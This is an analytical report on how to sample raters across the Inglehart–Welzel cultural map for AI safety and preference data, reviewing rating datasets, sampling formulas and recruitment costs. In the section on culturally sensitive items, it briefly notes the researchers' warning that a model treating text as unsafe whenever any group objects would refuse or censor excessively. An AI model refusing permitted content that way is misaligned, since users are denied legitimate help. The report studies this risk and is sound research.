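Adding zones to demographics reduced the variance between raters by an average of 4.6%. The average falls to 2.7% without CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18.5%. In PRISM it was 1.1%. Tested alone, zones reduced the variance by 5.1% and demographics by 5.3%, so map position predicts judgments about as well as the traits researchers already stratify by. Zones and demographics together still leave most of the difference between strict and lenient raters unexplained.

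Zones explain even less of the variation in the ratings themselves. In D3, differences between raters make up about 22% of that variation, and zones explain 5.2% of those differences, or about 1% of the total. In the model, the rest comes from the items, individual raters, and inconsistency that neither explains.

Even when zone explains only a small share of the variance in ratings, zone averages can differ noticeably. In D3, raters from the African-Islamic zone scored text 0.30 points more offensive than raters from English-speaking countries did, and Confucian raters scored it 0.19 points less offensive. The 0.49-point gap between the African-Islamic and Confucian zones is the widest in D3 and equals about three-quarters of the standard deviation between raters within a zone. With one rater picked at random from each of these two zones, the African-Islamic rater would give the higher offensiveness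 score about 71% of the time. Most gaps between zones are much narrower.

For a conversation in DICES that experts considered benign, the model's estimates imply that a typical American rater would say "unsafe" 11% of the time and a typical Indian rater 26%. A developer who filtered a chatbot's answers by majority vote might not notice the difference, because both groups usually say "safe". But a developer who trained the chatbot on individual ratings would get a more cautious one from Indian raters than from American raters.

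The direction of the effect also varies between datasets. Confucian raters were more lenient than English-speaking raters in D3 and NLPositionality, stricter in PRISM and CulturalFrames, and not detectably different in DIVE. PRISM and CulturalFrames are the two datasets in which raters from different places judged different things, so the apparent strictness may come from the conversations and images they judged. PRISM also had very few participants born in East Asia. African-Islamic raters were stricter in all five datasets, although the PRISM and NLPositionality estimates are too uncertain to be strong evidence.

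The effect of demographics on ratings can also vary by culture. In D3, women's offensiveness ratings were 0.26 points higher than men's in English-speaking countries but 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. A developer who recruited mostly men in both places would misjudge how the two populations differ. Saakyan and colleagues found no such interaction in the other seven datasets, but D3 is the largest and the only one that balances age and gender within each zone, so it may have been undetectable in the others.

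### Zones, scores or quadrants?

The researchers' main analysis uses zones, and an appendix contains versions that use continuous scores and quadrants instead. Developers need this comparison to decide how to use the map. The table shows how much each version changes the AIC relative to the base model, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

| Dataset | Zones | Continuous scores (best of four versions) | Quadrants |
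|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | −7.52 | −13.98 | −10.69 |
| CulturalFrames | −41.62 | −29.88 | −7.05 |
| PRISM | −7.26 | +1.80 | +4.72 |
| DICES-990 | −6.23 | −6.23 | −6.23 |
| NLPositionality | +4.37 | −2.19 | +1.19 |
| D3 | −195.93 | −119.96 | −208.59 |
| CREHate | +0.38 | −9.13 | −8.08 |
| Severity | −41.68 | −46.43 | −40.53 |

Saakyan and colleagues conclude that zones fit better than any version of the scores in most datasets, but this appears to rest partly on a misprint. The appendix gives the zone figure for NLPositionality as −4.37, while the main results give +4.37. The positive figure is correct, because the AIC was 5,277.75 with zones and 5,273.38 without, which means zones made the model worse. With the sign corrected, zones fit better than continuous scores in three datasets (CulturalFrames, PRISM and D3), scores fit better in four, and the two tie in DICES.

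The table is not strong evidence for continuous scores either, because it shows the best of four versions for each dataset: the traditional–secular score alone, the survival–self-expression score alone, both together, and both with an interaction, which lets the effect of one score depend on the other. If we choose the interaction version in advance for every dataset, scores still lead by four to three. If we choose the version with both scores and no interaction, zones do better on Severity and lead by four to three. Zones also lead by four to three once the models include demographics, because they then do better on CREHate. Since the lead depends on which reasonable model we choose, the comparison gives almost no evidence for either approach.

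The margins somewhat favour zones over scores. Zones' largest win is by 76 points, in D3, whereas scores never win by more than 10. But AIC differences tend to grow with the amount of data, and D3 has three times as many ratings as any other dataset. Quadrants also do better than zones in D3, with fewer quantities to estimate.

CREHate's five countries fall into only two zones, one with Australia, Britain and the US and the other with Singapore and South Africa. Singaporeans were more likely than raters from the first zone to call text toxic, and South Africans were about as likely or slightly less likely. Averaging Singapore and South Africa together leaves almost no effect of zone. Quadrants and scores separate the two countries and predict the ratings better.

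In PRISM, by contrast, participants born in the Confucian, Latin American and Protestant European zones all rated their conversations less safe than participants born in English-speaking countries did. These three zones are in different parts of the map, so no steady trend along either axis can describe the pattern, and neither scores nor quadrants improved the model. The difference might come from religious and colonial history, which the zones include but the coordinates leave out, or from the conversations people chose to have.

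The tie in DICES occurs because the dataset has only two countries, the US and India, so any variable that gives one value to all Americans and another to all Indians carries the same information. On the vertical axis, the estimated effect is −1.77 per unit and the countries are about 0.59 units apart. On the horizontal axis, it is −0.65 per unit and they are about 1.6 units apart. Multiplying effect by distance gives a difference of about 1.05 on both axes, which matches the estimated effect for zones and quadrants. Labelling the countries "East" and "West" would also give exactly the same AIC. DICES is therefore evidence that Indian and American raters differ, but it cannot favour one explanation of that difference over another.

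### The missing East–West test

Saakyan and colleagues did not fit an East–West variable to any dataset, so their results can't show directly whether the map predicts ratings better than the label does, but the D3 results strongly suggest that it does. Compared with raters from English-speaking countries, raters from the Confucian zone scored text 0.19 points less offensive, and raters from the West and South Asian zone scored it 0.15 points more offensive. If a developer combined equal numbers of both into an "Eastern" group, the group's average would differ from the English-speaking average by only 0.02 points. The developer would conclude that East and West agree about offensive text, even though the two Eastern groups differ by 0.34 points.

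A proper test would use the same model with two additions:

H_ij = β₀ + β_E · E_i + w_c(i) + u_i + v_j + e_ij

E_i is the East–West label, which is 1 for an Eastern rater and 0 for a Western one, and w_c(i) is the effect specific to the rater's country. The researchers would fit the model with E_i, then with the two map scores instead, then with both. If adding the scores to the model with the label reduced the AIC, the scores would contain information that the label lacks. If adding the label to the model with the scores reduced it, the label would reflect a difference that the ten survey questions miss, such as East Asians' greater ease with contradiction.

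D3 is the best existing dataset for testing this because it covers 21 countries and all four quadrants. Anyone running the test would first have to decide where Latin America belongs, and should report the result both ways. A more demanding check would leave out one country at a time and predict its average rating from the others, since a developer makes the same kind of prediction when choosing a country to represent its neighbours.

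The Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, derived an Eastern group of countries from people's answers instead of defining one in advance. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash: more people or fewer, the young or the old, humans or pets. They collected about 40 million decisions and grouped 130 countries by the strength of nine such preferences. They used hierarchical clustering, which merges the two most similar countries or groups at each step until only one group is left. The researchers then choose which step's groups to use.

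"The Moral Machine experiment" described three clusters. The Western one contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one contained Japan and Taiwan but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one contained Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence.

These clusters fit neither scheme well. Latin America formed its own group, which is consistent with the evidence from Krys and colleagues on how Latin Americans describe themselves, but not with a two-way split. Japan and Pakistan are far apart on the Inglehart–Welzel map, but they were in the same cluster, partly because people in both had a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old. On that question, an East–West label would have predicted answers better than the map's vertical axis.

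The Moral Machine experiment provides limited evidence about how raters judge AI output. Participants chose to take part, and many were young men. They decided what a machine should do in a crash, which is different from judging what a chatbot wrote. The three clusters of countries differed mainly in how strongly people held preferences that were common nearly everywhere, such as saving more lives. Still, the clusters suggest that which countries resemble each other depends on the question, so developers should be wary of any grouping untested on the kind of judgement their raters will make.

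### Birth, residence or nationality?

A developer has to pick a country for each rater to place them on the map, and a Nigerian-born nurse in Leeds could count as either Nigerian or British. In PRISM, zones based on country of birth lowered the AIC by 7.3, and zones based on country of residence lowered it by 4.2. Using every combination of the two raised it by 11.6, because there were too many combinations for the data to support. In DIVE, country of birth lowered the AIC by 7.5, while nationality raised it by 7.0. In NLPositionality, neither the country where people had lived longest nor the one where they lived now improved on the base model.

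Saakyan and colleagues therefore recommend using country of birth or of longest residence. They add that people with several nationalities may report whichever earns them the best pay on a crowd-work platform. Birth's advantage over residence in PRISM is slight evidence, at only about three points, but asking about both takes almost no extra effort. Developers who rely on current residence alone will count recent migrants as typical of a country they may barely know.

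### Items that only one quadrant objects to

Averages can hide the cases that matter most for safety, in which one population finds something harmful and the others don't. The researchers call an item culturally sensitive if most people in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. They start by treating every possible unsafe rate in a quadrant as equally likely, then update on the votes. This gives H_q, the probability that more than half of quadrant q would say "unsafe". The score for a quadrant is

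S_q = H_q × (1 − H_r) × (1 − H_s) × …

with one factor for each other quadrant that has at least three suitably mixed raters. An item counts as culturally sensitive if S_q is above 0.5.

One D3 item is a comment expressing disgust at the Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant considered it offensive, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. H is 0.98 for the first quadrant and 0.002 for the second, so the score with only these two quadrants is 0.98 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

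By this rule, between 11% and 14% of items were culturally sensitive in the four datasets with enough data to be informative (DIVE, DICES, D3 and CREHate). The average over six datasets was about 10% at a threshold of 0.5, about 3% at 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.9.

The lower figure is probably safer to quote. Suppose two quadrants have identical views, and 20% of people in each consider an item unsafe. If three raters from each quadrant judge it, the 0.5 threshold will flag the item 11% of the time by chance, compared with less than 1% at the 0.7 threshold. Most quadrants probably had more than three raters per item, which makes false alarms rarer, though they remain common for items that divide everyone evenly. A good check would be to randomly reassign raters to quadrants and count how many items the same rule still flags.

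Of the 915 flagged items across the six datasets, 484 were ones that only raters from the traditional, survival quadrant would have called unsafe. This is partly because some datasets have few raters from other quadrants, but the pattern also holds within D3 after allowing for that. Among items with enough raters from the traditional, survival quadrant, those raters were the only ones to object to 6.5%. The equivalent figure for the secular, self-expression quadrant was 2.9%. A developer with no raters from countries such as India would therefore miss more objections than one with no raters from countries such as Britain.

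A model can also err by treating too much text as unsafe. A CREHate item congratulates Uganda on fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant called it harmful, but only one of five from the secular, survival quadrant did. A model that treated both this item and the comment about the Church as unsafe for everyone would apply a different quadrant's judgment each time, always that of the quadrant more likely to object. Saakyan and colleagues warn that doing this routinely would lead to excessive refusals or censorship. Stratifying raters by quadrant, as they advise, would help a developer find such disagreements but would not settle how the model should handle them.

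### Can language models stand in for raters?

Recruiting people in every quadrant is expensive, so the researchers tested whether language models could supply the missing judgements. They asked each model to predict whether most raters in each quadrant would call an item unsafe, using 7,119 items from DICES, CREHate and D3. They trained two small models, Microsoft's DeBERTa-Large and Google's Gemma-3-4B, on part of the data. They gave two others, Google's Gemini-3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, a description of the map's axes and told them to imitate raters from each quadrant.

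They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" predictions that are right with the share of unsafe items that the model finds. A program that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe item, so it gets a respectable score without any understanding:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

where p is the share of items that really are unsafe. The models beat this program on DICES and CREHate but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three with all four quadrants. They did no better than it, or worse, on D3's secular, survival and traditional, self-expression quadrants. Those are also the quadrants with the fewest raters, and so the ones for which a developer would most want a substitute.

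Always answering "unsafe" is harder to beat on D3 than on DICES. Quadrant votes rated only 13% to 23% of DICES items unsafe, so that strategy scores between 0.22 and 0.37. In D3's traditional, survival quadrant, about 60% of items were rated unsafe, and it scores 0.75. The target is also noisy, since a few votes sometimes decide a quadrant's label, and a new panel from the same countries might not match it very well either. All four models are small or built for speed, and the much stronger ones now available might do better. The result is therefore a reason to test a model before relying on it, more than proof that no model could predict these judgments.

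A more modest use, flagging items likely to be culturally sensitive, looked somewhat more promising. The researchers trained DeBERTa and Gemma to tell 485 culturally sensitive D3 items from 485 that every quadrant considered safe, so that a developer could send the likely sensitive ones to a varied human panel. Gemma scored 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71, compared with 0.67 for always answering "sensitive", and only Gemma's improvement over that baseline was statistically significant. Models trained on D3 also failed to recognise sensitive items in CREHate and DICES, so a developer would need ratings from several quadrants on material like its own before such a filter could save any work.

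## How would a sample be drawn along the map?

A developer who wants raters from across the Inglehart–Welzel map has to decide how to divide the map and how many people to recruit from each part. Both decisions depend on what the sample is for. A sample that estimates the average person's preferences well may include too few people from a small population to determine what that group prefers, or to identify a response that only that group finds harmful.

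### What the sample is for

To estimate a world average, a developer should recruit raters roughly in proportion to population. To learn what each group prefers, the developer needs enough raters from every group, including the small ones. Finding harms that only one group sees is harder, because several raters from every group have to look at the same response.

Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and 12 people picked at random from the whole population judge each response. On average, 54% of responses (0.95¹²) would have no rater from the group. If the developer instead assigns each response three raters from each of four groups, including this one, members of the small group judge every response. If 70% of the group would object to a response, at least two of the group's three raters will object 78% of the time.

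Saakyan and colleagues look for items that raters in only one quadrant consider unsafe, and they accept as few as three raters per quadrant, which leaves little room for noise. If two of three raters object in one quadrant and nobody objects elsewhere, the item scores 0.57, just above the threshold of 0.5. A single objection in another quadrant lowers the score to 0.42, so the item isn't flagged. With ten raters per quadrant, seven objections in one quadrant and one in each of the others give a score of 0.87. But using more raters per quadrant means covering fewer responses. If 2,000 raters judge 20 responses each, their 40,000 judgements cover about 3,300 responses with three raters per quadrant, or 1,000 with ten.

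### Dividing the map

The simplest approach is to recruit from each cultural zone. Agarwal and colleagues chose the 20 countries in their PLURAL dataset this way. After picking Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe for their tests, they repeatedly drew a country from the zone with the fewest so far, breaking ties at random. Four zones ended up with three countries each and four with two. Unlike an East–West split, sampling by zone guarantees that Latin America and Orthodox Europe are both represented and that China and India are in separate strata.

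The method's weakness is that the countries drawn may not represent their zone well. In the African-Islamic zone, the draw added Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to Zimbabwe, so the dataset has no Arab or West African country. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, has 100 respondents, the same number as China.

Agarwal and colleagues used simulations to choose a sample size of 100 people per country. They drew respondents from the values survey and matched each country's mix of sex, age and education. With 10,000 simulated draws per country at each sample size, they looked for the smallest sample that kept the mismatch below 5% in 99% of draws. That sample was between 50 and 100 people for all 92 countries in the survey. This result shows that 100 people can mirror a country's demographics, but it doesn't show that they can measure its preferences precisely. If a country is evenly split on a question,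 a random sample of 100 has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 5 percentage points.

Saakyan and colleagues recommend sampling by quadrant instead, alongside age, gender and ethnicity. Quadrants capture much more of the map than an East–West label, but they acknowledge that one quadrant can combine very different countries, such as Confucian and Orthodox ones.

Countries near a boundary, like Britain and Canada, could also be placed on the wrong side of it. If a country's score is 0.05 above the line and has a standard error of 0.05, there is about a one in six chance that it belongs below. A developer can check whether this affects the results by running the analysis with the country on each side.

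Cutting each axis into more bins makes the countries in each bin more alike. If countries were spread evenly along an axis, k equal bins would leave 1/k² of the variance inside the bins. The table shows the effect of cutting both axes this way and dividing 2,000 raters equally among the cells. The standard errors are for a question on which a cell's raters are evenly split.

| Bins per axis | Cells | Variation in position left inside cells | Raters per cell | Standard error per cell |
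|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 9 | 11% | 222 | 3.4 points |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 125 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 25 | 4% | 80 | 5.6 points |

Three bins per axis looks like a reasonable compromise. With more bins, the cells quickly get noisier but hardly more uniform. Real countries are not spread evenly, so some cells would also be empty, and finer bins would leave more countries near a boundary.

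A developer can avoid drawing boundaries by choosing countries that are far apart on the map. One method starts with any country, then repeatedly adds the one furthest from its nearest already chosen country. If a developer starts with the US and picks from the six countries whose distances appeared earlier, the second country is Russia, 3.85 units away. Japan is third, 2.56 units from the nearer of those two, and Egypt is fourth, 2.29 units from the nearest of the three. These four countries happen to fall in different quadrants.

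But this method tends to pick countries at the edges of the map. It leaves out India, which is only 1.04 units from Egypt. If each missing country is represented by its nearest neighbour on the map, Egyptians would stand in for more than 1.4 billion Indians. The result also depends on which country is chosen first, and starting with India gives India, Sweden, the US and Russia. A sensible fix is to include the most populous countries first and use distance to choose the rest.

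### Choosing people by their own scores

All these designs assign raters the score of their country. A two-stage design instead starts by recruiting a large pool in several countries and asking everyone in it the ten questions behind the map. The developer then calculates each person's own position, using the weights and scaling from the published map, so a devout Swede is placed by their own answers instead of Sweden's score. Finally, the developer invites people from every part of the map.

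Zhang and colleagues used the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked their favourite response to 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast. For most prompts, some responses leaned towards opposite ends of one of the map's axes. People's choices varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was much the same in all five. For prompts like these, recruiting by country would have added little variety.

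The prompts were deliberately ordinary, and nationality may matter least for prompts like these. The study also scored people by the responses they chose, so it doesn't show whether their answers to the ten survey questions would have predicted those choices. A developer should test that on a few hundred people before paying to screen thousands.

Screening is affordable unless a cell is very rare. Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues earned £9 an hour and typically took about 15 minutes, so each was paid about £2.25. If the ten questions take two minutes, screening costs 30p a person at the same rate. For a cell with 10% of the pool, the developer screens about ten people to find one, so each rater costs about £5.25, including £3 for screening. For a cell with 2% of the pool, each rater costs about £17.25.

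Ten questions measure one person's values imprecisely. If scores from two sittings correlate at 0.7, people selected for scoring two standard deviations above the mean would, on average, score only 1.4 above it the second time, so the selected raters are less extreme than they look. Some of the questions, such as the one on homosexuality, may also be unsafe or illegal to ask in some countries.

The most serious risk is filling the part of the map with traditional and survival values with atypical people from countries where recruitment is easy. A Swede with the same score as a typical Pakistani still grew up in Sweden, and the European study of language models found that differences between countries barely shrank after matching people on fifteen other traits. Individual scores therefore work better alongside country quotas than in place of them.

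### How many raters from each group?

Suppose the map has been cut into four groups with 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the population, and the developer can afford 2,000 raters. Write n for the total number of raters, n_h for the number from group h, and W_h for the group's share of the population. Proportional allocation is

n_h = n · W_h

and equal allocation among H groups is

n_h = n / H

For a yes-or-no preference, the standard error within a group is √(p(1 − p) / n_h), where p is the share who say yes. The table assumes p is 0.5, which gives the largest standard error. The last column is a compromise that allocates raters in proportion to the square root of each group's population.

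| Population share | Proportional: raters (standard error) | Equal: raters (standard error) | Square root: raters (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 (1.6 points) | 500 (2.2 points) | 758 (1.8 points) |
| 30% | 600 (2.0) | 500 (2.2) | 587 (2.1) |
| 15% | 300 (2.9) | 500 (2.2) | 415 (2.5) |
| 5% | 100 (5.0) | 500 (2.2) | 240 (3.2) |
| Effective sample for the overall average | 2,000 | about 1,370 | about 1,830 |

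Equal allocation cuts the smallest group's standard error from 5 points to 2.2. But to estimate the population's average preference, the developer now has to weight the groups back to their true sizes, so a rater from the largest group counts ten times as much as one from the smallest. Uneven weights waste some of the sample. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of equally weighted raters that would be as precise:

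effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If four groups of 500 raters have weights of 10, 6, 3 and 1, the effective sample size is 10,000² / 73,000, or about 1,370. The actual sample of 2,000 is 1.46 times as large, a ratio called the design effect.

Losing 630 raters raises the standard error of the overall average from 1.1 points to 1.4, a small increase compared with the gain in the smallest group, where the error falls by more than half. The square-root allocation raises the overall error even less, but it leaves the smallest group with an error of 3.2 points. How much each group should count in the final model is a separate, moral question.

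Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise overall average for a fixed number of raters. It takes more people from groups that are large or internally divided:

n_h = n · W_h σ_h / (W₁σ₁ + W₂σ₂ + … + W_Hσ_H)

Here σ_h is the standard deviation of answers within group h, which for a yes-or-no preference is √(p(1 − p)). Suppose 90% of people agree in each of the three larger groups (σ = 0.3), while the smallest group is evenly split (σ = 0.5). Neyman allocation then gives the smallest group 161 raters, compared with 100 under proportional allocation. If all four groups were equally divided, the two methods would give the same result.

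So Neyman allocation does little for small groups, because it is designed only to estimate the overall average. It also requires knowing how divided each group is, which changes from one prompt to the next. Its more useful version divides each W_hσ_h by the square root of the cost per rater in that group, so a group whose raters cost four times as much would get half as many as it otherwise would.

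### More raters or more countries?

The standard errors in the table assume that raters come at random from everywhere in their group. In practice, a developer recruits in a few countries, and people from the same country tend to resemble one another. For m raters from each country, another of Kish's formulas gives

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation within the group that lies between countries. Suppose ρ is 5% and the developer wants to know what a whole quadrant prefers, using 500 raters.

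| Countries | Raters per country | Design effect | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 25.95 | 19 | 11.4 points |
| 10 | 50 | 3.45 | 145 | 4.2 points |
| 25 | 20 | 1.95 | 256 | 3.1 points |

If the developer recruits from only one country, the effective sample cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 20, however many people take part. This is a particular problem for an East–West split. A thousand Chinese raters can measure Chinese preferences very well, but if ρ is 5% across the East, they would be about as informative about "the East" as 20 people picked at random from across it. The formula assumes that the countries are chosen at random, so a developer who picks typical countries, or countries that cover the quadrant evenly, may do better.

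Each new country also has fixed costs, such as translation and checking. If adding a country costs C and adding a rater costs c, the most efficient number of raters per country is

m = √((C / c) · (1 − ρ) / ρ)

At $2,000 per country and $20 per rater, that is 44 raters per country. At $10,000 per country, it is 97. A developer with 2,000 raters who wants regional averages should therefore plan for at least 20 countries, and probably more. A developer who wants to train a separate model for each country needs many more raters in each, and so can cover fewer countries.

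### Estimating cells that nobody fills

Stratifying by several traits at once quickly creates more cells than a developer can fill. Combining age, ethnicity and politics would have given Petrova and colleagues 36 cells in the US and 60 in the UK. They instead used multilevel regression with poststratification, which estimates preferences from all the data together and then weights the estimates by population.

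The regression gives each language model a baseline score and an adjustment for each group, and adds up the adjustments that apply to a rater. An Asian Democrat aged 25 gets the adjustments for Asian raters, for Democrats and for people under 35, even if very few raters have all three traits. Poststratification then replaces the participants' mix with the census mix:

population score = θ + (1/√3)(Σ w_age u_age + Σ w_eth u_eth + Σ w_pol u_pol)

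θ is the baseline, u is a group's adjustment, and w is its share of the population. The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as that of one.

The regression also relies less on small groups' own results, a technique called partial pooling. In a simple version,

estimate = k · (group's own result) + (1 − k) · (prediction from the model)

k = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

where σ² is the variance among people in the group and τ² is the variance of true group results around the model's predictions. Suppose 70% of 20 raters in a country prefer response A, the one about duty in the example of the frail mother, and the model predicts 50%. If σ² is 0.25 and countries typically differ from their predictions by 5 points, so that τ² is 0.0025, then k is 20/120 and the estimate is 53%. With 500 raters, k is 500/600 and the estimate is 67%.

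This is probably the best use for the map's continuous scores. Instead of cutting the map into boxes, a developer can predict each country's result from its coordinates:

prediction = a + b·x + c·y

The data determine a, b and c. With no boundaries, borderline countries are no longer a problem, and the developer gets an estimate, with a wide margin of error, even for a country with no raters. If map position is unrelated to preferences on some prompts, as may be true of the everyday ones in the YouGov survey, b and c will be close to zero, and the map will do little harm.

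The method has two weaknesses. First, it adds up separate adjustments, so it misses cases where one factor's effect depends on another. In D3, for example, women gave higher offensiveness ratings than men in English-speaking countries but lower ones in Confucian countries. A developer can add terms for such interactions but has to suspect them first. Second, partial pooling pulls small groups with unusual preferences towards the model's prediction. This improves estimates on average but could hide the objections a safety study is looking for, so such a study still needs real raters in every cell.

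Poststratification also requires reliable population figures. Petrova and colleagues kept to the US and UK partly because they had census data for both countries. The values survey could supply figures for sex, age and education in many more countries, since Agarwal and colleagues used it for that purpose.

### Who can be recruited?

Online panels often have the fewest participants in the places where the map shows a need for more raters. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in five countries to judge their models, but Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so they used 176 people in the other three, India, Brazil and Japan. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters, mostly in the US and UK because more raters were available there.

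Recruiting migrants is one way around this, but it can make the strata less meaningful. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduced the DIVE image ratings, recruited only people living in the US or UK who were fluent in English and had at least a technical or community college education. To fill its "East Asian" group, it combined Prolific's East Asian and Middle Eastern categories, though Japan and Egypt, for example, are far apart on the map. Asking for country of birth would avoid this, but some countries are not on the map, so Saakyan and colleagues had to drop DIVE raters born in countries including Nepal, Sri Lanka and Sudan.

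Agarwal and colleagues tried another workaround because their evaluators were mostly young and male. They asked each evaluator which response was more typical of values in their country, instead of which one they preferred. This reduces the effect of an unrepresentative panel, but it can't replace preference data because it measures what people believe about their compatriots, and those beliefs may be stereotypes.

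More money helps, but it doesn't guarantee a representative sample. Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 raters for their preference dataset, Community Alignment, in the same five countries as their survey, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. At those rates, an hour each from 2,000 raters would cost between $56,000 and $180,000, compared with $16,000 at $8 an hour. The researchers gave their supplier demographic targets, but the first wave missed them so badly that they ran a second for under-represented groups. Even then, 69% of the Indian raters were men. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software.

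Education was the hardest trait to balance. Only 15% of the Indian raters had stopped at secondary school or earlier, and the figure rose to just 23% in a subset that the researchers balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The instructions were in English, although two-thirds of the comparisons were in other languages. Raters also had to explain some of their choices in English so that the supplier could check their work. These requirements probably kept out many people with less schooling.

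Weighting can correct for this, but it reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 80% of the people a developer wants to represent stopped at secondary school or earlier, but only 15% of 1,192 raters did. Each of those raters would have to count about 23 times as much as a better-educated one, and the effective sample size would be about 280. The weighted result would also depend on whether the few less-educated people who joined an online panel and knew English resemble those who didn't. Inglehart and Welzel's finding that educated people's values are much closer to those of their compatriots than to those of educated foreigners is somewhat reassuring about differences between countries, but it doesn't remove the bias within a country.

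YouGov drew better samples for Zhang and colleagues' survey, matching each country on education and region as well as age and gender. People answered in French, Italian, Portuguese or English, and Indians could choose between Hindi and English. But they only picked responses to 20 ready-made prompts, whereas the typical Community Alignment rater held 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons. A developer could use both kinds of sample by giving the same short set of prompts to the long-term panel and to a representative survey. Where the results differed, the developer would know not to treat the panel's preferences as the country's.

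## Is it enough to sample more varied people?

A developer can recruit raters from every part of the cultural map and still train a model that suits only some of them. If the candidate responses all reflect similar values, raters with other values can't pick one that reflects theirs. If training merges everyone's choices into one set of scores, a larger group can outvote a smaller one, and two equal groups with opposing preferences can cancel each other out.

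### Twenty-one models with similar values

Zhang and colleagues used their 15,000-person YouGov survey to compare what people want from a chatbot with what chatbots produce. Each person got 20 prompts from a pool of 60, and each prompt came with four responses from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's ordinary answer. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a value dimension and a balanced one in between. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of the map's two axes.

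A secular or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's score on each axis was the average of their choices. Most people in all five countries scored near the middle, but each country had a substantial share of people in every quadrant.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular, or more oriented to self-expression, than the balanced response. It agreed with the researchers' hand labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, almost every model fell in the secular, self-expression quadrant. The researchers took the lowest model score on each axis and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

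The models may suit more than 41% of people, because the main analysis leaves out every choice of Llama's ordinary answer, which many people evidently like. People picked it 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Leaving out those choices gave an American perhaps three per axis. Picking at random would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the spread within countries is probably noise. The main analysis also can't show that the ordinary answer was more popular in some countries than in others, although the quality of the translations may have contributed to that difference.

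### Asking for answers that differ

The evidence on candidate responses is stronger. Developers usually produce them by giving a model the same prompt several times with some randomness, a method called temperature sampling. This changes the wording more than the values. When the prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's answers began with "Of course!" On average across the models, 15% of four-response sets included at least one response expressing traditional values, and 30% included at least one expressing survival values.

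Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely. They implement this by asking a model to write all four responses at once and telling it that the responses should represent diverse values. One of GPT-4o's answers then treated the chat as a welcome break, while another suggested spending five minutes on the task first. Coverage of traditional responses rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival responses from 30% to 53%, although the researchers didn't mention the map in the instruction. A developer would need about 1,700 sets instead of 6,700 to collect 1,000 choices in which a traditional response was available.

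The researchers also tested what a model can learn from each kind of set. They had GPT-4o play a rater who, on prompts from PRISM, always picks the response closest to one end of an axis. They then trained Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge whether the new answers were closer to that end than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training produced no overall shift along the axis. The table shows the results for the smaller of two Llama models, which was first trained to imitate the chosen responses and then trained with DPO.

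| Value the simulated rater prefers | One model, temperature sampling | 21 models, temperature sampling | One model, negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Win rates with negatively correlated sampling were mostly between 70% and 90% across both models and three fine-tuning methods, though they were usually lower for secular-rational values. The new method beat the original PRISM responses, which came from 21 models, in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by showing it examples instead of training it.

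This suggests that recruiting more varied raters may not be enough to fix a model. The simulated rater preferred traditional answers every time, yet the model trained on ordinary responses from a single Llama model didn't become more traditional. A panel of only traditional people would probably have done no better.

It is less certain that negatively correlated sampling captures what real people want. The experiment covered only the map's two axes and used a language model to judge diversity. If a model writes a caricature of a religious answer, religious raters may reject it, and the developer will wrongly conclude that they prefer secular answers. In a pilot with about 200 people per country, the researchers let participants describe the answer they wanted when none of the responses suited them. A developer could do the same with a small part of any panel. Changing the language is another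 easy way to add variety, since some of the models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons, while PRISM has 27,172. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses. Raters saw four responses in each turn of a conversation. In the first turn, three were negatively correlated and one was ordinary, and in later turns all four were negatively correlated. At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. The demographically balanced subset has 2,215 raters.

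The five countries come from only four of the map's eight zones: English-speaking, Catholic Europe, Latin America, and West and South Asia. The dataset has no raters from the Confucian, Orthodox European, Protestant European or African-Islamic zones. A developer who used it for an East–West comparison would have only India to represent the East, without Japan or China. It also lacks countries like Russia, which combine secular values with survival values. Agarwal and colleagues compare PLURAL, their synthetic dataset, with this dataset.

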